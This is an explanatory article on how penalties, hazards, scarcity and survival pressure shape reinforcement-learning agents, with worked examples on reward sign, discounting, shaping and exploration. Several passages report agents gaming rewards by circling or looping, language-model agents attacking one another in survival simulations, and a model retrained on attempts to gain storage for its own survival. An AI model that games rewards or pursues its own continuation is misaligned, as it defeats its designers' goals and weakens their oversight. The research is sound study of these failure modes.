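# Penalties and survival pressure in artificial agent environments: do they produce more varied and more desirable behaviour?

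## What are penalties, hazards and survival pressure, and why might they improve behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in a world, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The world may be a maze, a video game, a simulated ecology or a workshop with a real robot in it. Its designer decides what the agent can gain and lose there, including whether it faces penalties, dangers, hunger or scarce food. As early as 1948, Alan Turing sketched a machine that makes random choices provisionally, cancels them after a "pain" signal and makes them permanent after a "pleasure" signal. This idea has since grown into a broader argument that a harsh world steers agents away from bad actions and makes their behaviour richer.

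### A foraging agent

A simple example of an agent is a forager on a ten-by-ten grid with berry bushes. At each time step, its state consists of its position, the bushes in view and the energy it carries. It takes an action, such as stepping north or eating a berry, and the world returns a new state and a reward, say +1 for each berry. The forager's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often a set of probabilities (north 60 per cent of the time, east 40). An episode is one run from a start to an end, after which the world resets. These definitions follow *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning.

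Training does not aim at the next berry alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a berry on the next step counts as 1 and a berry ten steps after that counts as about 0.35. A forager that finds one berry at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return. It requires some exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know.

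### Four ways to make the world harsh

"Harsh" covers at least four design choices, and an experiment on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A penalty is a negative reward attached to an action, a state or the passing of time. Sutton and Barto's chapter describes a robot that receives +1 for every empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The task continues after a rescue, because the rescuer recharges the robot and it goes back to work. A step cost is a small penalty that the designer applies at every step, whatever the agent does, and it tends to favour short routes. The alternative is a positive-only design, which has no negative rewards and gives nothing for unwanted actions.

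A hazard is a feature of the world that can injure the agent or end its episode, whether or not it carries a penalty. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) separates hazards from penalties. Its agents fight in a room where a circular safe zone shrinks to nothing, and every agent outside it steadily loses health. The shrinking zone is equally lethal in the mildest and most competitive versions, but the rewards differ. The mildest version gives 1 for each step alive and 0 for each step dead, each kill and the moment of death. The most competitive gives 1 for each step alive, −1 for each step dead, 100 for each kill and −100 for the moment of death.

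Scarcity means there is too little of a needed resource for every agent to have as much as it could use. It can exist without danger or negative rewards. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which language-model agents earn energy by doing jobs, introduced scarcity by cutting the number of available jobs from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models then stayed active for fewer rounds, but the three small models stayed active throughout, so scarcity does not necessarily cause hardship for every agent.

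Survival pressure is a rule that removes the agent from the world unless it keeps obtaining what it needs. The forager burns a unit of energy each step and is removed when it has none left. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) formalises this as a budget that losses can exhaust, after which the agent collects no further reward. *Eden* (2021), a survival-game framework for testing learning algorithms, varies the pressure by setting the maximum store of food and water an agent can carry to 100, 150 or 300. A higher maximum makes survival easier, but it also lets an agent live long while acting unreasonably, so lifespan becomes a poorer measure of good decisions.

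A hazard and survival pressure can produce different behaviour. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021), evolved players of the video game Pong that only had to avoid a fatal state found a paddle position that produced an endless rally with no scoring. When the experimenters then required players to win points at regular intervals to stay alive, the players evolved to use another position, from which they could not lose points and occasionally won them.

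### Death as a penalty nobody wrote down

Suppose ordinary bushes give the forager one berry per step. A richer bush on a cliff edge offers three berries once, but picking them carries a probability p of a fatal fall. Staying with the ordinary bushes is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The cliff is worth 3 + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 10, or 12 − 9p, so it is the better choice only if p is below about 22 per cent. A fall reduces the forager's return by 9, the discounted value of the berries it would have eaten later, even though no rule gives a negative reward for falling.

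How much the forager loses by dying depends on how much reward it could otherwise expect. If it finds a berry only every tenth step on average, its future is worth 0.9 instead of 9. The ordinary bushes are then worth 1 in total and the cliff at least 3, so the forager does better at the cliff even if it is certain to fall. Scarcity can therefore weaken a hazard's deterrent effect, and a designer who combines the two may need an explicit penalty for dying to restore it.

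Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove the general version for idealised agents. They define death as the point at which the agent stops receiving anything from its world, and show that a return-maximising agent treats this exactly as it would treat entering a permanent state with zero reward. If rewards are never negative and some alternative gives a positive reward, an agent that knows how its world works avoids certain death. If every reward is negative, the same agent seeks death, because zero is higher than any reward it could get by staying alive.

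With that caveat, a designer can often express the same goal as either a reward or a penalty. In Sutton and Barto's example, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The designer can give a reward of +1 for every step before the pole falls, or a penalty of −1 when it falls, discounted so that a later fall counts for less. Both favour keeping the pole up as long as possible.

Death also differs from an ordinary penalty in that the agent cannot learn from it. Martin and colleagues show that an agent with a single life becomes more confident that its world is safe each time it survives a risk, because the only evidence to the contrary would be its own death. The forager avoids this problem because its designer restarts the episode after a death and carries over what was learned.

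### The argument for harsh worlds

The case begins with animals. Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, argues that the core function of pain is to direct behaviour away from harm, in the short and the long term, and models it as a reinforcement-learning signal. Hunger fits the same mould. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and an ideal set point, and reward as the reduction of that distance:

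reward = d(state before) − d(state after)

Suppose the forager has a set point of 100 units of energy. At 60 units, a meal of 20 reduces its distance from the set point from 40 to 20 and earns a reward of +20. At 100 units, the same meal overshoots the set point and earns −20. The designer no longer has to assign a reward to each meal, because the reward depends on the agent's energy level. With a suitably curved drive function, the agent also becomes averse to risk, and it can learn to act ahead of a disturbance it can predict. In simulations, whole-body movement appeared as a side effect of the need to reach food. This is a good account of where rewards could come from, but the modeller still chooses the shape of the drive function, and much of the behaviour follows from that choice.

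A penalty can deter behaviour that a reward of zero would not. Suppose a flower bed lies between the forager and a bush. The path across the bed reaches a berry on the third step, and the path around it on the fifth, so with γ = 0.9 the two are worth 0.81 and 0.66. If trampling the flowers merely earns nothing, the forager takes the short path. A penalty of 0.2 on the second step lowers that path's value to 0.63, so the detour is worth more. The can-collecting robot is an even better example. If its −3 for being rescued were replaced with zero, a rescue would be a free recharge, and searching on a nearly empty battery would never be worse than driving home to charge. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, describe prohibiting certain sequences of actions as a common role of punishment in the field.

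Moving away from a bad action, however, does not guarantee a better one. This hardly matters for a forager with four directions to choose from, but it matters a good deal for a robot arm with a continuous range of movements. In a companion paper, *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, the same researchers therefore train a simulated arm with an algorithm that changes its choice of movements only after better-than-expected outcomes.

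The last and boldest claim is that danger and shortage force agents to find new ways of living. Fanti argues that competition and co-evolution play a fundamental role in the capabilities and diversity of living things, because when one agent improves, the others must improve too. The claim about shortage also has some experimental support. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) scattered rewards at random through a maze and gave each one only to the first agent to reach it. Agents that followed others found the rewards already taken, and novel behaviour emerged. The method was simpler than Novelty Search, an earlier algorithm that rewards unusual behaviour directly, and outperformed it.

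That result favours scarcity but is not evidence for penalties, since a latecomer loses only the prize. The appeal to nature may also misidentify the cause of variety. *AI-GAs* (2019), a proposal for algorithms that generate their own artificial intelligence, attributes life's variety to the creation of niches, which indirectly creates pressure for diverse behaviour, while the pressure within each niche is to perform well. On this view, the number of kinds of forager that a harsh world produces should depend on how many ways there are to survive in it.

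### Two claims and how to measure them

The argument concludes that harsh worlds make behaviour both more varied and more desirable. Either claim could be true without the other. Foragers that invent six ways to rob their neighbours show varied but undesirable behaviour, and a forager that sits beside one bush all day is well behaved but shows little variety.

The plainest measure of variety is the number of different states an agent visits: how many of the hundred squares the forager has stood on. Another is a count of distinct strategies, which requires the experimenter to say what makes two strategies different. *AI-GAs* recommends comparing what agents do and not the numerical weights inside their neural networks, since a nearly infinite number of weight settings make a robot fall over immediately. A third measure is entropy, which describes how evenly a policy spreads its probability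 over the available choices:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A forager that picks each of four directions a quarter of the time has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum. One that goes north 97 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three directions has about 0.24 bits. Entropy is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into a high score, because a forager that moves at random gets the highest one. Entropy can also differ between individuals and the group. Ten specialists, each with a different fixed habit, have low entropy individually but vary widely as a group.

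There is no formula for desirability, so experimenters count harm done (attacks, injuries, deaths), rules broken (steps on the flower bed) and resources preserved (bushes still bearing fruit at the end). They should preferably count things the reward leaves out, because if the return itself is the measure, any successful training looks like good conduct. A survival-based reward does not ensure desirable behaviour either. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) observes that the hand-made rewards in almost all earlier work on survival did not guarantee the intended behaviour, and proposes maximising the probability of surviving several steps ahead.

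Even sensible measures can give conflicting results. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) placed 16 language-model agents on a nine-by-nine grid, held the number of resource sites constant and raised each agent's upkeep.

| Upkeep | Action entropy | Trades | Attacks | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 0.76 and 0.79 | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 29 | 61 | 2 |
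| 6 | 0.86 | 16 | 39 | 1 |

When upkeep rose from 2 to 5, the agents' actions became somewhat more varied, trade more than doubled and attacks fell, but fewer agents survived to the end. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs trades against deaths. Attacks may also have fallen partly because fewer agents were left to make them. Each of the higher settings was run only once, so the figures are more useful for illustrating how hard it is to measure improvement than for showing what pressure does.

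### Trained agents and prompted agents

Those 16 agents also differ from the forager, which learns from dying. Each time the forager dies, the episode restarts, and over thousands of episodes training changes its policy so that the actions that led to death become rarer. Evolution can have a similar effect across generations, because agents that die early leave fewer copies. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, usually enters such experiments with its weights fixed. The experimenter describes the world and its rules in a written prompt, and the model replies with an action. Its death in the game removes a character from the simulation but does not change the model.

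The prompt in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) listed the energy rules (2 units to move, 1 to stay) and the options to share with or attack other agents, but set no goal of survival. Any effort to stay alive therefore comes from the model's earlier training and the wording of the prompt. The same difficulty remains when the agents face real consequences. In *OpenLife* (2026), every call to the model draws on an energy budget, and exhaustion counts as operational death, but the researchers did not hide the nature of the project, and several agents engaged with the research itself. Experiments like these measure how a model responds to pressure it can read about, and provide little evidence about what an agent would learn from pressure if it started from scratch.

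The two cases can overlap. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) let a language model attempt actions in a computer system with limited storage, then retrained it on the records of attempts that gained it usable space. This training changes the model's weights, but the prompt also states the goal. Failed attempts are left out of the training data rather than given a negative score, so the scheme is close to a positive-only design despite its survival framing.

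## What changes when rewards are negative instead of positive?

In a simple foraging world, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it eats a berry and 0 for every other step. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward and changes nothing else, the agent receives 0 and −1 instead, but eating a berry still earns it 1 more than not eating one. Whether the agent should then behave differently depends on whether it can influence how long its episode lasts.

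### Adding a constant to every reward

Call the constant c. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward gives a new return of

G′ = (R₁ + c) + γ(R₂ + c) + γ²(R₃ + c) + … = G + c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, adding c = −1 to the reward at every step lowers the return of every policy by 10, from every starting state. A forager that eats at every step drops from 10 to 0 and one that never eats drops from 0 to −10, so the gap between them stays at 10. The best policy therefore does not change, although the constant may still affect what an agent explores while learning.

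An episode that ends after T steps contains only T copies of the constant:

G′ = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The shift now depends on T. With γ = 0.9, it is 1.9c for a two-step episode and 6.5c for a ten-step episode. Suppose the forager can choose between a two-step plan with a return of 3 and a ten-step plan with a return of 5. It should choose the longer plan. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the returns become 1.1 for the short plan and −1.5 for the long one, so the forager should switch. Any deduction above about 0.43 per step reverses the choice, while adding a positive constant favours longer episodes. Without discounting, the shift is cT, which has no upper limit, so even a small constant can outweigh a large reward if the episodes differ enough in length.

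The sign of the rewards doesn't affect what an agent should do if every episode has the same length, for instance because episodes always end after 200 steps. With hazards and survival pressure, episode lengths vary. An agent that can die, escape or finish early has some control over the episode length T, so the sign of its rewards affects what it should do.

The sign of the rewards matters because ending an episode is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero, as Martin and colleagues showed for death. If a designer subtracts 1 from the reward at every step of the agent's life but leaves that state at zero, ending the episode becomes more attractive. To restore the original preferences, the designer also has to subtract for the steps the agent misses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, subtracting an extra 9 at the final step does this exactly, because every episode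 then loses a discounted total of 10, however long it lasts.

### A grid world with two exits

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, varies only the reward per step in a standard textbook example. A robot starts in one corner of a grid with three rows and four columns, and the episode ends when it reaches either of two exits.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
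| Row 1 | start | | | corner |
| Row 2 | | wall | | exit worth −1 |
| Row 3 | | | | exit worth +1 |

The robot moves as intended 80 per cent of the time and slips sideways the rest of the time, 10 per cent to each side. If it bumps into a wall, it stays put. Future rewards are not discounted. The good exit is five moves from the start by either of two routes, one down the left side and along the bottom, the other along the top and then down past the bad exit. The bad exit is four moves away.

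Gao gives the best policy for five levels of the step reward. The last column shows the robot's chance of ending at the bad exit under each policy, calculated over all the possible slips.

| Reward per step | Best policy | Chance of ending at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | avoids both exits and never leaves | 0 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | takes no risk at all, even if this means bumping into walls many times | 0 |
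| −0.04 | takes the safer route and accepts a small risk only beside the bad exit | 1.4% |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the risk of a slip | 2.7% |
| below −1.6284 | generally heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one | 79% or more |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges, but the overall trend is clear. The robot becomes less careful as conditions get worse, which Gao states as a rule: "the better the conditions, the more conservative the policy."

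The reason is easiest to see in the top right-hand corner, directly above the bad exit. If the robot pushes left, it usually moves at once, but each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of dropping it into the exit. Allowing for repeated attempts, it has a one-in-nine chance of falling and spends about 1.1 steps in the corner. If it pushes up against the wall instead, it cannot fall, but it leaves the corner only when it happens to slip left, which takes ten steps on average. The safe option therefore takes about 8.9 more steps, which add up to 0.197 at a penalty of 0.0221 per step. Falling gives the robot −1 instead of the 0.77 it could expect from the neighbouring square, a loss of 1.77, and a one-in-nine chance of that loss also averages 0.197. The robot's best choice switches from pushing up to pushing left when the penalty per step rises above 0.0221.

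The step penalty gives the robot a reason to finish quickly, while the −1 gives it a reason to avoid the bad exit. If the designer raised the penalty at the bad exit from 1 to 10, then by the same calculation the robot would keep pushing against the wall at any step penalty up to about 0.12. The grid world therefore supports the claim that penalties make agents careful when the penalties are for dangerous outcomes, but contradicts it when they are for the passing of time.

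A penalty that the robot receives once per episode has neither effect. In *MDP*, Hahsler programs the same world but removes the step penalty from the move into an exit. Every finished episode contains one such move, so the expected return from the start rises by exactly one step penalty, from 0.705 to 0.745, and the best policy stays the same.

### Giving up early

Designers often add a step cost to make an agent hurry, and it can make the agent give up instead. Consider a simulated predator that loses 0.1 for every second of a hunt. It can leave the field at once for a penalty of 1, or it can hunt for 20 seconds and catch prey worth 10 with probability p. Ignoring discounting, the two choices are worth

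leave: −1

hunt: 10p − 20 × 0.1 = 10p − 2

Hunting is better only if 10p − 2 is greater than −1, which means p must be above 10 per cent. A predator with a lower chance of success does better to leave, even though the penalty for leaving is ten times the penalty for a second of hunting.

A learning agent's p can change with practice. A skilled predator that succeeds half the time averages a reward of 3 per hunt, so hunting is the best policy this world allows. A beginner that succeeds once in fifty attempts averages −1.8 per hunt and loses less by leaving. If training makes it leave every time, it gets no more practice at hunting, and p stays at 2 per cent. Training can therefore lead to a policy the designer did not want, even when the best policy under the reward scheme is the intended one.

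One repair is to remove the time penalty. A hunt is then worth 10p, which is never negative, so the predator never gains by leaving, but it also has no reason to hurry. The other is to set a penalty of more than 2 for leaving, since the predator can't lose more than that in a hunt. This works here because the hunt has a fixed maximum length. Without one, the accumulated time penalties of an unsuccessful hunt could exceed any fixed penalty for leaving.

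### Stalling and going in circles

Positive rewards create the opposite problem. In the grid world, the robot never leaves if every step gives a positive reward, because it can collect small rewards indefinitely and they eventually add up to more than the +1 at the good exit. To stall like this, an agent only has to learn that reaching the exit ends the episode and stops the rewards.

An agent can also collect the same reward repeatedly by moving in a loop. In a classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward scheme was positive-only, rewarding progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards as it approached the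 goal and losing nothing as it moved away.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Every move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal before the final one. A step forward is now worth +2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 for every two moves it makes back and forth. Without discounting, it can eventually collect more than 100 this way, so it should never go to the goal.

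The example contains a penalty on every move, so some negative rewards do not prevent loops. A loop is worth repeating if the rewards around it add up to more than zero. A person who trains an agent with praise and criticism can create the same problem by praising each good move generously and criticising the moves back too mildly.

Discounting makes looping less rewarding, because later laps count for less. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever in Klassen's row is worth about 51, whereas riding straight to the goal from the far end is worth about 103. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501, much more than riding straight to the goal. A designer therefore has to be more careful about loops when the agent is meant to be far-sighted.

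OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the same thing in a commercial video game, where an agent went round in circles for reward instead of finishing a race. The company suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented this, which is plausible, since a modest penalty is enough to make circling lose more reward than it gains. Mistakes in reward design also occur outside games. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws.

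### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Some of the best evidence on the effect of a reward's sign comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a hand-written reward. In the adversarial version, researchers train a classifier alongside the agent to estimate the probability D that a given move came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D) and log D. Both give higher rewards to moves that look more like the expert's, but the first is always positive and the second is always negative.

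*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that when rewards are positive, an agent can do better by not imitating the expert, even if the classifier works perfectly. Its smallest example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so an ideal classifier assigns them D = 0.5, and the positive formula gives a reward of about 0.30. The move into the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48. The expert never moves back from 2 to 1, so the reward for that move is roughly zero. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total reward is 0.77 for the expert's path and 1.06 for the loop.

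The sign of the reward had a large effect even when the researchers switched off reward learning. They fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every move, so the positive formula gave the agent a constant reward for staying in the episode. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward and the episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a standard method that copies the expert's moves directly. The positive formula had worked well on this kind of task in earlier research, and part of that success evidently came from rewarding the robot for staying upright.

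The same formula did badly on tasks where speed matters. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people in virtual-reality headsets guiding a simulated robot arm, either to reach one of three blocks or to push one block next to another. Even with 600 demonstrations, the agent trained on the positive formula failed completely. Their solution follows the logic of the final charge described above. The algorithm uses the demonstrations to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of counting it as zero, so ending is attractive when the expert would have ended the episode and unattractive otherwise. With this change, the agent quickly learned both tasks.

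Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two distortions survival bias and termination bias. They also calculate how high the discount factor γ, the weight an agent gives to future rewards, must be for survival bias to appear. Suppose a perfect judge gives a reward of R for each move the expert would make and 0 for any other, and the agent is one move from finishing. Finishing earns R once. Alternating forever between a wrong move and a right one earns R on every other step, for a total discounted value of γR/(1 − γ²). This total exceeds R whenever γ is above about 0.618. Designers usually set γ close to 1, so nearly every agent in practice weights future rewards heavily enough to stall.

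The experiments used five small grid tasks. In the empty room and the room with a locked door, only success ends the episode. In the other three, the episode also ends if the agent opens the wrong one of four doors, opens a blue door before a red one, or steps into lava. Each figure is a success rate over 60 attempts.

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
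| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative (untrained classifier) | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned end reward (Kostrikov and colleagues' method) | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive and negative, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The constant negative reward penalises every step, and the agent solves the empty room every time because only reaching the goal ends the penalties. With four doors, the agent goes to the nearest one. Jena and colleagues give its success rate as 25 per cent in their text, which is what chance would produce, and 38 per cent in their table. This is an experimental case of the predator's early exit, because any door ends the penalties and the agent has no incentive to find the right one.

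The trained negative reward did much better, although it too was never positive. So a negative scheme need not produce early exits if its penalties are clearly smaller for good moves than for bad ones. On the last three tasks, the trained negative reward trailed the mixed formula by 2 to 7 attempts out of 60, which is too little to settle much with three training runs per method. The always-positive reward did far worse, and its episodes ran until the time limit in every task.

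Jena and colleagues argue that the learned end reward performed poorly because it can't distinguish between endings, so if the expert's episodes end, it favours any ending, whether at the right door or the wrong one. However, they tested their own version of the method, which gathered its training data differently from the original.

Mixing positive and negative rewards removes the bias only if both signs occur when they are needed. Jena and colleagues prove that if a classifier always gives +R for the expert's move and −R for any other, neither looping nor leaving early can beat the expert's path. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined the same mixed formula in an earlier algorithm and found agents ending their episodes early. At the start of training, a real classifier can easily tell the agent's moves from the expert's, so nearly all its rewards are negative. The problem appeared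 in tasks where the goal is to stay alive, and none of Jena and colleagues' five grid tasks is like that.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The bonus for riding towards the goal was a sensible idea, because an agent that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. Researchers call adding intermediate rewards "shaping". Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which of these rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy.

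The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent is rewarded for an increase in potential and penalised for a decrease. Over a whole path, the terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), minus the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. For example, the agent gains γΦ(s₁) on arriving in state s₁ and one step later loses Φ(s₁), which discounting reduces to the same amount. The same argument applies from any later state s, where the value of every action falls by Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that only hints of this form carry the guarantee for every possible world.

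In Klassen's row of positions, the potential rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal. A step forward still gives +2, but a step back now gives −4 instead of −1. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before the designer added any hints. The bicycle's reward scheme lacked a penalty for riding away equal in size to the bonus for riding closer. It needed that penalty to cancel the bonus, whether or not harshness is useful in itself.

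If an episode can end in several ways, the designer has to give every end state a potential of zero. Otherwise the last term will not cancel, and the hint will make some endings more attractive than others. This also explains the extra penalty of 9 on the final step. Suppose γ is 0.9, every living state has a potential of 10, and the end state has a potential of 0. The formula then gives a penalty of 1 for each ordinary step and 10 for the last one, which is the same step penalty plus the extra 9. A step penalty is therefore a potential-based hint only if the final step carries this extra penalty.

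A good potential estimates how much return the agent can still expect. Ng and colleagues tested a grid world in which each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, going in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal would get about 0.8 squares closer per step on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The potential is −12.5 at ten squares away and −11.25 at nine, so the hint is +1.25 for moving a square closer and −1.25 for moving a square away. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up a series of flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

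If the designer knew the true value of every state and used those values as the potential, the best action in every state would be worth exactly 0 and every other action less than 0. Learning would then be easy, as Klassen notes, because the agent would no longer need to look beyond the next step. The agent could also do no better than avoid penalties. Yet its best policy would be the same as in the original world, which might have contained only positive rewards, so the proportion of negative rewards is a poor guide to how harsh a world is.

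The guarantee applies only to the best policy, and training may still find that policy slowly or not at all. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that several earlier studies reported faster learning with potential-based hints, but mostly in grid worlds and other small systems. Most successful robots learned from ordinary shaping rewards, which have no such guarantee. Their designers accepted the risk of loops and early exits because these rewards are simpler to write. They presumably expected to spot bad behaviour in simulation and adjust the reward values.

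### Step costs in a world with traps

In the grid world, penalties for each step seemed to cause recklessness. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, reached a more favourable result for such penalties with robots that have to avoid traps such as steep slopes or staircases. The robot's first priority is to reach the goal, and its second is to save time. The paper compares two ways of representing these priorities, a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for every action until the robot gets there.

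Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 20 steps or a short route of 5 steps past a staircase. On the short route, it has a 50 per cent chance of falling down the stairs. If it falls, it stays at the bottom forever and continues to receive any penalty given at each step.

| Reward scheme | Safe route | Staircase route |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.9 | −8.8 | −7.0 |
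| −1 per step, no discounting | −20 | minus infinity |

With discounting, the robot should risk the stairs under both schemes. The discounted step costs on a path equal a constant plus nine times the discounted goal reward, so the two schemes rank all plans identically. Without discounting, a fall has an unlimited total step cost, so any plan that might end in a trap is worse than any plan that surely reaches the goal. Koenig and Liu prove more generally that if a sure way to the goal exists, the best plan under undiscounted step costs is guaranteed to reach the goal. Discounted step costs and discounted goal rewards do not provide this guarantee. An undiscounted goal reward would also favour the safe route here, at 1 against 0.5, but it would give the robot no reason to hurry once it was on a safe path.

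Discounting causes the trouble because it limits the total penalty a trap can impose. With γ = 0.9, step penalties that continue forever add up to only 10, not much more than the 8.8 the robot incurs on the safe route. Koenig and Liu interpret a discounting agent as optimistic in the face of uncertainty. Gao reads γ = 0.9 as a 10 per cent chance at every step that there will be no next step. On that reading even the safe route is risky, since the robot has only about a 14 per cent chance of surviving to collect its reward on the twentieth step.

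Most learning algorithms use discounting, so removing it is not always an option. Koenig and Liu propose deleting selected states before planning, which lets a standard planner avoid traps even with a discount factor. Avoiding traps then no longer depends on the reward, but the method requires knowing where the traps are.

Step penalties have opposite effects in the grid world and the staircase. In the grid world, the bad exit ends the episode and stops the penalties, so a high enough step penalty makes that exit attractive. The staircase traps the robot without ending the episode, so the penalties continue and make the trap worse. Death in a simulated world normally stops the penalties, as the bad exit does, but a designer can continue them after death. Fanti's most competitive fighting game does this by deducting 1 for every step an agent spends dead.

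## Do penalties make an agent explore more or less?

A penalty can leave the best policy unchanged and still affect whether an agent finds it, because it influences which actions the agent tries while learning. Two results that seem to contradict each other involve penalties on different actions. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that an agent can search an unknown world efficiently if it is penalised for every action, familiar or not. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found that a penalty of less than a hundredth of the final reward made agents stop looking for the goal altogether. This penalty applied only to wrong steps, so an agent could avoid it by staying where it was.

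### A corridor where every move costs 1

The algorithm in the first result is Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. The number estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and then updates that estimate:

new estimate = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

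All estimates start at zero, every action has a reward of −1, and the run ends at the goal.

Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, trace such a run through six states, which are easiest to picture as squares in a corridor. From square 1 the agent can only step to square 2. From squares 2 to 5 it can either step forward or fall all the way back to square 1, and square 6 is the goal. The agent doesn't know where an action leads until it has tried it. When two estimates are equal it takes the action that leads back, which is the least helpful habit it could have here. With γ = 1, its estimates develop like this:

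| Square | After 4 moves: forward / back | After 14 moves: forward / back | After 21 moves: forward / back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 / none | −2 / none | −3 / none |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −2 / −2 | −2 / −4 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | −1 / −2 | −2 / −2 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | −1 / −3 | −1 / −3 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −3 | −1 / −3 |

The agent first reaches square 3 after four moves. Its estimates for both actions there are still 0, so it falls back to the start. When it returns, the estimate for falling back is −2 and the estimate for stepping forward is still 0, so it steps forward. The same thing happens in squares 4 and 5. After 14 moves, the only action it has never tried is the step from square 5 to the goal. It wastes two moves on a tie in square 2, then walks straight to the goal, arriving on move 21.

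Now suppose the designer removes the step cost and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Until the agent gets there, all rewards and estimates stay at zero, so the table doesn't record what the agent has tried. Because the agent goes back when estimates tie, it moves between squares 1 and 2 forever. An agent that breaks ties by tossing a coin eventually reaches the goal, but it needs four heads in a row after leaving square 1 and takes 46 moves on average.

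The 21 moves also show why a step cost limits the search. The nine final estimates in the table add up to −21. Each update replaces the highest estimate in the current square with −1 plus the highest estimate in the next, so over a whole run everything cancels except the −1s, and the total falls by one per move. No estimate can fall further below zero than the true cost of reaching the goal by that action. In this corridor the true costs add up to 39, so the agent must arrive within 39 moves however it breaks ties.

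The gap widens quickly as the corridor gets longer.

| Squares | Most moves the agent can need with a step cost | Average moves when tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39 | 46 |
| 10 | 125 | 766 |
| 20 | 550 | 786,430 |

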